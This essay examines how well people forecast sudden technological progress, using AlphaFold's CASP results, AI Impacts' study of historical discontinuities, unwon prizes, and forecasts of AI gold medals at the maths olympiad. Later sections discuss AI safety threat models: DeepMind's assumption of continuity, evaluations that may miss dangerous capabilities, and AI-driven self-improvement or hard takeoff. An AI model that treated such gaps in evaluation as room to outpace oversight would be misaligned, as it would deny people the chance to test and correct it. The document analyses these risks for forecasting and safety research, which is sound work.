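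AlphaFold came first but had the best model for only about a third of the targets. AlQuraishi calculated that its improvement on the hard targets was about 1.8 times the average gain from 2012 to 2016. The second-best group, led by Yang Zhang, improved by almost exactly that average. AlQuraishi thought that combining Xu's distance predictions with Zhang's more sophisticated software for building shapes might have rivalled AlphaFold. Xu's and Zhang's groups worked separately and largely in secret, because research teams guarded their discoveries until each contest ended.

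### A forecast from December 2018

AlQuraishi then extended the trend, including AlphaFold's result. He wrote that if the trend continued, the average score on the hard targets might reach about 85 in two more contests, or four years. At that point, people could call the problem of predicting overall shapes solved.

He warned that there was "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue without new ideas. Laboratories were not publishing new protein structures any faster, so waiting for more data would not help. He also suspected that people had left the conference a little too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and its excellent engineering might not bring a second gain of the same size. Even AlphaFold was still a long way from a solution on a stricter version of the score that halves all the distance limits.

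He did not publish his longer-range expectation at the time. In 2020 he recalled thinking that getting the details right would take another ten years, so scores above 90 for most targets would not come until the late 2020s.

This was a better forecast than most in the earlier cases. It named a measure, a value and a date, and its author knew the methods well, having built one himself. It didn't include a probability, so nobody can give it a Brier score.

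### AlphaFold 2, 2020

DeepMind returned in 2020 with a largely redesigned system. The first AlphaFold, like its rivals, had reduced the related sequences to a table of how strongly each pair of positions varied together, whereas AlphaFold 2 kept the sequences themselves. It used attention, a technique from language processing in which a network learns which parts of its input to focus on. The network made a rough map of distances from the sequences, used the map to identify the most informative sequences, and then improved the map, repeating this many times. It could learn to ignore sequences that didn't belong and to detect patterns involving three or more positions that a table of pairs would have missed.

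DeepMind also trained the whole system end to end. In 2018 the network predicted distances, and a separate program then searched for a shape that fit them. Predicted distances can contradict each other. For example, a network could predict that A is 3 ångströms from B, B is 3 ångströms from C, and A is 10 ångströms from C, which is impossible. AlphaFold 2 produced the positions of the atoms directly, so training could adjust every part of the network to reduce the error in the final shape. The system also estimated the likely error in each part of its predicted structure, and these estimates proved accurate.

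AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 was 92.4. By AlQuraishi's count, it had the best model for 88 of 97 targets, and only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. On the hardest targets it averaged 84.6 (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021, *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round*), while the best models from all the other groups together averaged 66.5.

The assessors had seen the models in August, three months before the announcement, without knowing who had made them. One of them, Nick Grishin, said that "either this group is close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow". Lupas's group, which was also assessing that year, could check for cheating because it had X-ray data on a microbial protein that it had failed to interpret for almost a decade. No team could have copied the structure, since nobody had solved it, but a sufficiently accurate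 model would make the data interpretable. The group readily solved the structure using AlphaFold 2's model.

The organisers measured how closely the targets resembled known proteins and found that the targets were harder than in the previous few rounds, so an easier contest can't explain the result either.

### How wrong the forecast was

AlQuraishi wrote in December 2020, "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid." Some people had quoted his earlier post as a correct prediction, but he said it was not. How wrong he was depends on which of his expectations we check.

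| What AlQuraishi expected in 2018 | Expected date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of about 85 on the hard targets | 2022 | AlphaFold 2 averaged 84.6 in 2020 |
| Median error of 4 ångströms | 2022 | 1.6 ångströms in 2020 |
| Scores above 90 on most targets | Late 2020s | About two-thirds of targets in 2020 |

AlphaFold 2 reached almost exactly the score in his published forecast, but one contest, or two years, earlier than he had predicted. The match is slightly less close than it looks, because Kinch and colleagues included some borderline targets in their average. He was much further off on the details, which he had expected to take most of a decade longer. Even in November 2020, when he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of around 80.

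Many others shared his belief that the last stage would be slow. In 2008 the organisers had added a category for refining models that were already roughly right, because they assumed that only physics-based methods could reach atomic accuracy. Kryshtafovych and colleagues now think that assumption was wrong. No refined model came close to the accuracy that AlphaFold 2 achieved directly.

AlQuraishi also noticed that the next-best group in 2020 was close to his trend. On the hardest targets, even his trend may have been too optimistic for the rest of the field. In Kinch and colleagues' figures, the best models from everyone except DeepMind averaged 66.5 in 2020, compared with 62 for the best models from all groups in 2018, including AlphaFold. At that rate, the average would have reached 71 in 2022 and 85 in about 2028. This calculation is a little too pessimistic because the targets were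 harder in 2020.

So he forecast the field fairly well but missed one team, which is a serious mistake in a contest because the result depends on the best entry. The desert race had a similar problem, since the average vehicle in 2005 had only a small chance of finishing but the best ones had a good chance.

### What a better forecaster could have used

DeepMind's first entry was the most obvious clue, because about ten people, most of them from outside the field, had beaten dozens of experienced groups. AlQuraishi reasonably concluded that the effect might happen only once, but it was at least as plausible that a team that had just learned the subject would improve faster in its second contest than in its first. DeepMind also liked problems with a clear score and a public ranking, and coming close to a famous prize gave it a strong reason to return.

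A very crude method, assuming that the latest gain would repeat, would have done better than his careful one. The best models' scores on the hardest targets rose from about 40 in 2016 to over 60 in 2018, so another gain of the same size would have put the 2020 score at a little over 80. The actual score was about 85. But one large gain is weak evidence of a second, and people who extended the gains of the late 1990s in this way would have been wrong for more than a decade. Equal gains in score may also differ greatly in difficulty, since going from 60 to 85 means getting most of the details right.

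Computing power was another advantage. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 for a few weeks on hardware that it considered roughly equal to 100 to 200 graphics processors. The two leading academic groups said they had used about four for a couple of weeks, according to Oxford Protein Informatics Group. Nobody outside the company knew AlphaFold 2's figure before the conference, but anybody could have guessed in 2018 that Google's sister company had far more hardware than a university laboratory. A forecaster who added up the whole field's resources would have been misled. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the other contestants together probably had far more people and computers than DeepMind, but divided them among many competing groups.

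The DeepMind team also grew, and its summary for the 2020 contest listed 18 people as joint first authors. AlQuraishi points out that these were full-time professionals with one shared goal, while academic laboratories depend on students who leave after a few years and need papers of their own. He had correctly explained DeepMind's 2018 success in much the same way, but he didn't use that explanation to forecast its success in 2020.

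It was harder to judge which methods would succeed. Attention was already well known from language processing, and AlQuraishi had built the first end-to-end system for predicting protein structure. But his system did badly in the 2018 contest, partly because it made little use of related sequences. In December 2018, the public evidence suggested that end-to-end training was elegant but uncompetitive. A forecaster could have listed it among several promising ideas, but would have had no good reason to expect it to win.

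DeepMind had much better evidence because it could test its systems at any time on known structures left out of the training data. It set aside 1,820 of them for the first AlphaFold, according to figures quoted in Helliwell's *DeepMind and CASP14*. These tests gave the company something like Stanford's log of miles between failures, but outsiders could not see the results.

Outsiders got one look at DeepMind's progress before the official result. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the CASP community pooled and openly shared its models of ten viral proteins whose structures were unknown. Laboratories later solved two of the structures, and DeepMind's models were by far the most accurate. But the community's software for picking the best models had rated them poorly. Only one program put a DeepMind model first, and only for one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that programs that looked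 for agreement between models failed because DeepMind's were so different from all the others.

The evidence available in December 2018 might have justified about a one in five chance that the best team would average 80 or more on the hard targets in 2020, and a much lower chance of a median above 90 across all targets. A forecaster with those numbers would still have been surprised, but less so than people who relied on a single trend line for the whole field.

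### Whether AlphaFold 2 solved the problem

The organisers announced in 2020 that AI had solved the problem for single proteins. Whether they were right, and whether the turnaround came in 2018 or 2020, depends on what counts as a solution. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say the 2018 results already amounted to a solution for most targets if a correct fold is enough. If the standard is a score above 90, AlphaFold 2 met it for about two-thirds of the targets in 2020.

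Some critics objected that AlphaFold 2 needs sequences from related proteins, whereas a real protein folds without that information. This objection became somewhat weaker in 2020, when scores no longer fell for targets with few known relatives, as they had in earlier contests. DeepMind's own larger tests still showed some loss of accuracy with fewer than about 30 related sequences. General-purpose AI systems rely on such data too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, and much less accurately when they couldn't.

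Another objection is that AlphaFold 2 gives a protein's final shape but does not explain how the protein folds into it. Lupas and colleagues accept this and list movement and binding to other molecules among the system's other omissions. They conclude that it solved the basic problem for most proteins and was a first step towards the rest.

The crystallographer John Helliwell was more sceptical. Four days after the announcement, he called it an undoubted breakthrough in predicting folds, but wanted to see how precisely individual atoms were placed, case by case. He noted that about a third of all proteins contain metals and that nobody could predict which metal would bind where. Proteins also change shape as they work, so a single structure can't fully describe them. He thought that estimating a model's accuracy without an experiment was still unsolved, but AlphaFold 2 was already doing so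 reliably. The organisers also found that it had modelled the surroundings of zinc and haem correctly in three targets, although neither was included in its input.

AlQuraishi defended the word "solved" by distinguishing scientific problems from engineering ones. In a scientific problem, nobody knows whether a route to the answer exists, so finding one may take a year or a century. In an engineering problem, experts know which pieces they need, however much work remains. He thought AlphaFold 2 had turned most of the remaining problems, including those involving groups of proteins that bind together, into engineering problems. He made an exception for the problem of how proteins fold, which he said might take five, ten or a hundred years to solve.

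This is more useful to a forecaster than the argument about a word because it implies a prediction. If he was right, progress on groups of proteins should have come quickly once people adapted the new methods. He said this step would be easier than the one DeepMind had just taken.

### The contests since 2020

Predictions of protein complexes, which are two or more proteins bound together, improved little in 2020. The organisers expected the next contest to be exciting because one academic group was already applying the new methods to complexes. CASP (2026) describes the 2022 rise in accuracy as a second enormous jump, driven mainly by AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it. Experts who had missed the first jump anticipated this one, probably because they could already see the method that would produce it.

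*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) reports no significant change for single proteins in the 2024 contest, because for most of them the models already matched the experiments about as closely as experimental error allows. No system, however good, could have raised the score much further. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that the contestants had not missed any folds, though they still had trouble with irregular regions and with proteins that change shape when they bind to others.

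Complexes remained harder to predict. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30% of the targets were very challenging, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Groups did worst on antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise, which are very important in drug design. Antibodies evolve in the body within weeks, so a database of sequences from different species offers few clues about how a particular antibody will bind. AlQuraishi's prediction therefore held up well for complexes in general, but the antibodies show that an engineering problem can remain unsolved for years when the data the method relies on are missing.

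Deep learning had even less success with RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA that also folds into complicated shapes. In 2024 it did no better than older methods, and both did very badly when no similar structure was known. Scientists have determined far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, which may explain much of the difference. A forecaster who based expectations for RNA on the progress with proteins would have been too optimistic.

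CASP has also begun to test whether programs can predict the different shapes that one molecule takes. The organisers set ten such targets in 2024, too few to establish a trend. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* reports that, for five of the targets, some groups produced reasonably accurate models of both shapes.

For the 2026 contest, the organisers looked for targets that current systems can't model well. CASP told laboratories in its call for targets that a protein was probably too easy if AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 system, could already model it well. By the middle of the year, the contest had released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets. Choosing hard targets makes sense for a contest that wants to encourage research, but it makes the results harder to use for forecasting, because average scores may stay level or fall while the systems improve. Measuring progress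 after 2024 would require running old and new systems on the same targets.

The 2026 conference opened in Rome on 30 November. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes and the new category for antibodies and other immune molecules. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best of their models. Top rankings don't show how accurate the models were, and a team could win the immune category while getting most of the targets wrong.

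## How often progress is sudden, and how often prizes go unwon

Scores on CASP's hardest proteins barely rose for more than a decade and then roughly doubled between 2016 and 2020. To estimate how common such jumps are, a forecaster needs more than this one case. The evidence should cover many technologies, including some that improved steadily, and a list of prizes that includes the ones nobody won.

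The best-known attempt to measure how often technologies progress suddenly is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, wanted to know whether AI was likely to improve in jumps. Katja Grace and three colleagues last made major changes to the study in April 2020.

### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin, and for measures with historical data, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day. They estimated how fast each measure had been rising, then compared each new value with the value expected at that rate.

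Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, but only five have passed, so the measure is 95 years ahead of its trend. In general:

jump in years = (new value − last value) / (past gain per year) − years since the last value

AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years a moderate discontinuity and anything above that a large one. Short or noisy records can produce large apparent jumps by chance, so Grace also judged whether each new value lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend, and called those that did "robust".

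*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 38 trends, although it also gives the number as 37. Ten events caused large, robust jumps in at least one measure, and another five caused moderate, robust jumps. A further 48 caused jumps of at least ten years' progress, but from trends so unclear that the jumps may mean little.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
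| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
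| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Large, robust jumps occurred in 32% of the trends. The average trend had about one per thousand years, but these jumps made up about 14% of all the progress. The yearly rate of 0.1% is the starting point for estimating whether a measure will jump next year. To estimate whether a particular milestone will arrive as part of a jump, the starting point is 14%, because a single jump can pass many milestones.

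Several famous inventions are missing from the table. Penicillin caused no jump of ten years or more in US deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest and helped start the deep learning boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. She considers much of the data unreliable, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the ten large events.

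### What the large jumps had in common

Some sudden jumps happened because a technology had to cross a threshold before it counted at all. Ships were the fastest way to cross the Atlantic until 1919. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' plane could reach about 30 mph, so with enough range it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the liners. When Alcock and Brown made the crossing, in pursuit of a newspaper's cash prize, they averaged about four times the liners' record speed. The airspeed record had only one jump of more than ten years of progress between 1903 and 1976, and it was 19 years. Steady progress in airspeed therefore produced a jump of 351 years in the Atlantic record.

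The intercontinental missile was similar. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane of the time. Grace points out that someone who had watched rocket speeds rise faster than plane speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump in speed.

Other jumps were in qualities that few people were trying to maximise. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun set its altitude record only because the German army wanted to shell Paris from 75 miles away. In the study, the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had two discontinuities in total, neither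 large.

Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor depended on surprises in basic physics. Physicists discovered fission only a few years before the bomb. The 1987 material superconducted at over 90 kelvin, although the accepted theory seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30.

A jump also often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. In a piece published in April 2020, Grace concluded that a jump may signal more fast progress, though she called this a quick observation that needed checking. Protein scores had recently changed pace by then, and AlphaFold 2 raised them again seven months later.

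### AlphaFold in years of progress

AI Impacts did not study protein prediction, but its method is easy to apply there. The best models of CASP's hardest targets scored about 60 in 2018 and about 85 in 2020. How large a jump this was relative to the earlier trend depends on which years are used to calculate that trend.

Lupas and colleagues give no yearly rate for the standstill from 2002 to 2016, which ended with a score of about 40. The calculation below assumes that scores rose by a total of 3 points over those 14 years. It starts in 1994 from 20, the score of a random model.

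| Years that set the trend | Points gained per year | Years of progress in the 2020 gain | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2018 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1994 to 2018 | 1.7 | 15 | 13 |
| 2002 to 2018 | 1.4 | 17 | 15 |
| 2002 to 2016 | 0.2 | 117 | 115 |

The same result therefore counts as no discontinuity, a moderate one or a large one, depending on the years chosen. The last row also depends heavily on the assumed 3-point rise. If scores had risen by 6 points in those years, the jump would be 56 years. If they had not risen at all, the jump would be undefined, because the formula would divide by zero.

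The size of the 2018 jump depends just as much on the baseline. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi put the gain at 1.8 times the recent average, which means 3.6 years of progress in two, a jump of 1.6 years. Measured against the standstill, the rise from 40 to 60 would be a jump of about 91 years. He told readers to take his comparison "with a mountainful of salt" because it relied on so few contests.

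The recent trend seems the better choice for judging 2020, because by then better statistics and deep learning had clearly ended the standstill. But a trend based on two contests is very weak. The score is also capped at 100, and even a perfect score in 2020 would have been only two years ahead of the trend from 2016 to 2018, so no method could have produced a discontinuity on that measure.

The answer is different if progress is judged against people's expectations. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020), quotes the Nobel laureate Venki Ramakrishnan as saying that the advance came decades before many people in the field would have predicted. Those people were apparently still thinking of the standstill. They may also have been thinking of atomic detail, where there was hardly any trend to extend before 2018.

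### Prizes that nobody won, or won late

The selection effect applies to prizes too, and four that get less attention than the desert race went differently.

In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. A team from Southampton University flew about 64 metres in November 1961, and six months later another British aircraft, the Puffin, flew about 900. Ten years later the record was still only a little over a kilometre, although a forecaster extending the early trend would have expected a winner almost at once. The early aircraft could also barely turn. The American engineer Paul MacCready won the prize, which had risen to £50,000, in August 1977, about a year after starting work. He had built a very light, slow plane that his team could repair quickly and fly again. Straight-line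 distance, the obvious measure of progress, was a poor guide to whether an aircraft could turn, which the course also required.

The Google Lunar X Prize, announced in 2007, offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a vehicle on the Moon, move it 500 metres and send back video. The organisers extended the deadline several times, finally to March 2018, and then ended the contest without a winner because none of the five finalists could launch in time. One finalist, Israel's SpaceIL, crashed a lander on the Moon in April 2019. A private company first made a soft landing there in February 2024. It had never entered the contest, and NASA was paying it to carry instruments.

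DARPA's Launch Challenge, announced in 2018, asked companies to put small satellites into orbit twice within weeks, from different sites and at short notice. Two of the three finalists dropped out. The third, Astra, had until 2 March 2020 to make its first flight. It stopped the countdown that day, less than a minute before launch, because of a doubtful sensor reading, and DARPA ended the contest with no winner. Astra first reached orbit in November 2021, but a single launch would not have met the contest's terms.

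NASA's Regolith Excavation Challenge most resembles the desert race. Robots had half an hour to dig up at least 150 kilograms of imitation lunar soil and put it in a container. No team won in 2007 or 2008. In October 2009, the winning robot moved more than 400 kilograms, and two others also passed the threshold. Few people outside the field have heard of this turnaround.

| Prize | Time limit | Result |
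|---|---|---|
| Kremer prize | None | Won after almost 18 years |
| Google Lunar X Prize | Extended to March 2018 | Unwon |
| DARPA Launch Challenge | First launch by 2 March 2020 | Unwon |
| Regolith Excavation Challenge | Repeated in 2007, 2008 and 2009 | Won at the third attempt |

Both unwon prizes had a final deadline. If Kremer had closed his prize after ten years, it would now count as a failure too. An unwon prize is therefore weak evidence that a task was impossible, and better evidence that it needed more time than the organisers expected.

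We can't estimate a win rate from these four examples because they were chosen for being neglected, which biases them towards failure, just as fame biases the usual examples towards success. A fair estimate would require a complete list of prizes and a consistent way to treat extended deadlines, higher rewards and changed rules.

Without such a list, a forecaster can fall back on Laplace's rule of succession, which treats every possible success rate as equally likely at the start. After *n* attempts with *s* successes, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at

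(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of a winner in the next desert race after the failed one of 2004, and a 1 in 4 chance for the 2009 digging contest after two failures. For the Kremer prize, 17 full years without a winner give 1 in 19, or about 5%, for the following year. The rule avoids the absurd forecast that a contest nobody has won will never have a winner. But it does not account for the entrants' underlying performance, so anyone who has seen good test results should estimate a much higher chance.

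### From rare jumps to gradual AI

The argument that AI will improve gradually starts from the rarity of sudden jumps in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no convincing reason to put the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above the "extremely low base rate for all technologies", but left the question open. When Grace reported the expanded study in 2020, she said discontinuities were more common than she had previously thought, though still not that common.

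Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), relies on a version of this argument. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will rise fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. If that is right, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of systems and prepare for the next. The assumption allows for surprises that are not too large, frequent or general. For example, a sudden gain in one narrow skill may do limited harm because the system's other skills still limit what it can do.

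Shah and colleagues also explain why heavily funded fields should progress smoothly. Thousands of researchers divide a big problem into many smaller ones. If a system works only when all of these are solved, solving one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and a breakthrough in one adds little. With 100 independent contributions of equal size, the relative variation in the total is a tenth of the variation in each one. Researchers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, so a single insight worth many years of work becomes harder to find. The paper then cites AI Impacts' study as a check on this reasoning and concludes that large jumps are rare in highly optimised fields.

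The reasoning is plausible, but the study is a weak test of it. Many of its trends, such as the height reached by artillery shells, were not things that thousands of people were trying to improve. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a large jump, which fits the theory, but six is a small number. Grace herself listed as an open question whether trends jump less when more effort goes directly into them. The theory also depends on the contributions being fairly independent. Dozens of groups worked on protein prediction, and one team's redesign still raised the best score by 25 points.

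### Objections to the argument

AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so its sample should overstate how often trends jump. It treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. This favours the view that AI progress will be gradual, as long as AI resembles the technologies in the study.

The choice of measure is a more serious problem. The percentage growth rate of ship sizes was rising, and against a trend that allows for this, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of its time. Against a trend of steady percentage growth, it was about 400 years ahead. The first transatlantic telegraph was 2,085 years ahead for a 140-character message, but it was so slow that a ship would have been faster for any text longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a huge advance in explosive power per kilogram, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar.

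AI researchers disagree in the same way. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky says that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, contained very little new technology and yet broke the trend in Go performance. Whether it was a small step or a leap therefore depends on whether one counts technical ideas or wins. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* notes that the industrial revolution looks like a break on a graph of the last 10,000 years, but also fits a single curve of accelerating growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits recent AI gains as the combined effect of two separate technologies, the basic models and their ability to reason step by step. On this account, the exponential growth ends unless there are further breakthroughs.

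This objection shows that a base rate for "jumps" means little until somebody names the measure and the curve, but it doesn't show that AI will jump. Forecasters should use the measure that matters in practice, which is often a pass/fail result. Shah and colleagues admit that people may identify a smooth measure only after a sudden gain has surprised them. They consider threshold effects the most convincing reason to expect jumps in AI, but argue that jumps are rare in other fields that also have thresholds. Yet at least three of the ten large events (the Atlantic flight, the missile and the nuclear bomb) involved a threshold, so thresholds deserve more weight than the paper gives them.

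Warning signs may also fail. Developers often test for weaker abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a better way of using an existing model could improve both kinds at once. Shah and colleagues accept a similar risk, that outsiders could find a technique that suddenly makes a widely available system more capable.

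The last objection is that past technologies may be a poor guide to AI, because AI can help to improve itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether this feedback could keep AI progress accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power and human labour. For that to happen, AI has to take over more research tasks and need less computing power for the tasks it already does, and both changes have to be fast enough. Using data on recent progress, the model produced self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The speed of the efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other factor. The model does not estimate when this would happen, but a roughly even chance of it is very different from a base rate of one large jump per thousand years.

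Shah and colleagues anticipate this objection by defining continuity in relation to the inputs. If AI systems do more of the research, research effort rises sharply, and rapid progress would be predictable from the trend in effort. The plan could still work, because AI systems could also do more of the safety research. But this definition does little to help forecast the year of a breakthrough, since the same smooth curve could span ten years or ten months. Sarma and colleagues add that if companies made rapid progress internally but released products slowly, outsiders would see little of it until afterwards. AI Impacts counted its jumps in calendar years, for technologies that mostly depended on human labour. Its 0.1% a year is therefore a poor starting point for AI once AI does much of the research, although the 14% share of progress may still be useful.

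## Forecasts of machine success at the mathematics olympiad, 2021 to 2026

More than two years before an AI system reached gold-medal level at the mathematics olympiad, several people and groups published probabilities of success. In most of the earlier cases, we know what people expected only from remarks, often made afterwards, and even AlQuraishi's careful forecast for proteins included no probability.

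The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students that dates from 1959. Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each of the six problems is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42, and a correct answer without a proof earns very little. About one contestant in twelve wins a gold medal, so the score needed for gold depends on how everyone else did. It was 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Anyone forecasting a gold medal therefore has to allow for a threshold that nobody knows until the marking is over.

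In 2019, researchers including the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, a challenge to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the olympiad. The AI would receive the problems and give its answers in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, leaving no room for dispute over the marking. It would have as much time as the students, and its makers had to make it open source before the contest began.

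### A forecasting contest on easier problems

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. His research group had helped create one of them, MATH, from problems in school mathematics competitions. The problems are easier than olympiad problems and have short final answers, so a program can mark them. The best AI system at the time got 6.9% of them right, while an olympiad gold medallist got about 90%.

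Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

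The results for MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range forecasters had considered 90% likely. Low stakes may explain part of the error, since the average payout was about $20 per question. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, around $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

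The size of the error also depended on a coincidence. Google published its language model Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day the 2022 question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if the paper had come out one day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been a little too high. The same forecasters had predicted 52% for June 2025, so they expected roughly the right gain, but three years too late.

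Forecasts improved the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023, and the actual score of 69.6% fell near the middle of his predicted range. People did better once they could see which method was working, as they had with protein complexes after AlphaFold 2. Some also had more information than others. One participant in the forecasting contests stayed out of the MMLU questions after learning the score of OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4 many months before the public did.

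### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, argued about how AI would develop. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, at least in fields where many people were working. Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict and that a single new technique could make a great difference. They looked for an event whose probability they clearly disagreed on, and settled on an AI winning a gold medal at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025.

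In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) estimated an 8% chance of machine success at the olympiad and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, also had a forecast of about 8% at the time of their exchange. Yudkowsky had said he would not be surprised by a run of startling theorem-proving results in 2023 and a win in 2024.

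Christiano's estimate had started below 4%. He raised it after looking at real olympiad problems and medal thresholds, because he saw how much luck was involved. A program can solve many geometry problems by converting them into algebra and calculating, and some other types of problem also suit machines. In some years four solved problems are enough for gold, and an AI would have four attempts.

He thought an AI was less likely to solve the hardest problem at any of the four olympiads, and gave this a probability of 4%. One commenter, who had sat on the jury of another mathematics competition, thought the two probabilities were too similar. The commenter pointed out that the five easiest problems in 2015 were of kinds that a specialised program might solve. Such a program could have scored 35 points without being close to solving the hardest one.

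Christiano also wrote that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. But he warned that the bet was a poor test of trend extrapolation because there was hardly any trend to extend. Theorem proving had also attracted little investment, so a surprise there would be weak evidence against his view that crowded fields progress smoothly.

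### The 2022 tournament

Later in 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast events in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, then tried to change one another's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which scored the first results, superforecasters put the probability of an AI winning gold by July 2025 at 2.3%, while the AI experts put it at 8.6%.

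Minerva's result was already public when participants made their final forecasts that autumn, and at least one cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The superforecasters had reasons for caution, because Minerva produced answers to school problems, while the olympiad requires proofs of much harder ones. Even so, 2.3% seems too low, given that there were three more olympiads to go and the best score on an easier test had just risen sevenfold.

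### From silver to full marks

| Olympiad | AI systems | Points out of 42 | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | People translated the problems into formal language; some solutions took up to three days |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think; an experimental OpenAI model | 35 each | Proofs in English, within the students' time limit |
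| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0; Huawei's Celia | 42 each | No human help, with a deadline after the students' exam |

DeepMind scored 28 points in 2024, one short of gold. The same score would have won gold in 2021, when the threshold was 24. In 2025, DeepMind and OpenAI both scored exactly the minimum for gold. Olympiad markers graded DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its own.

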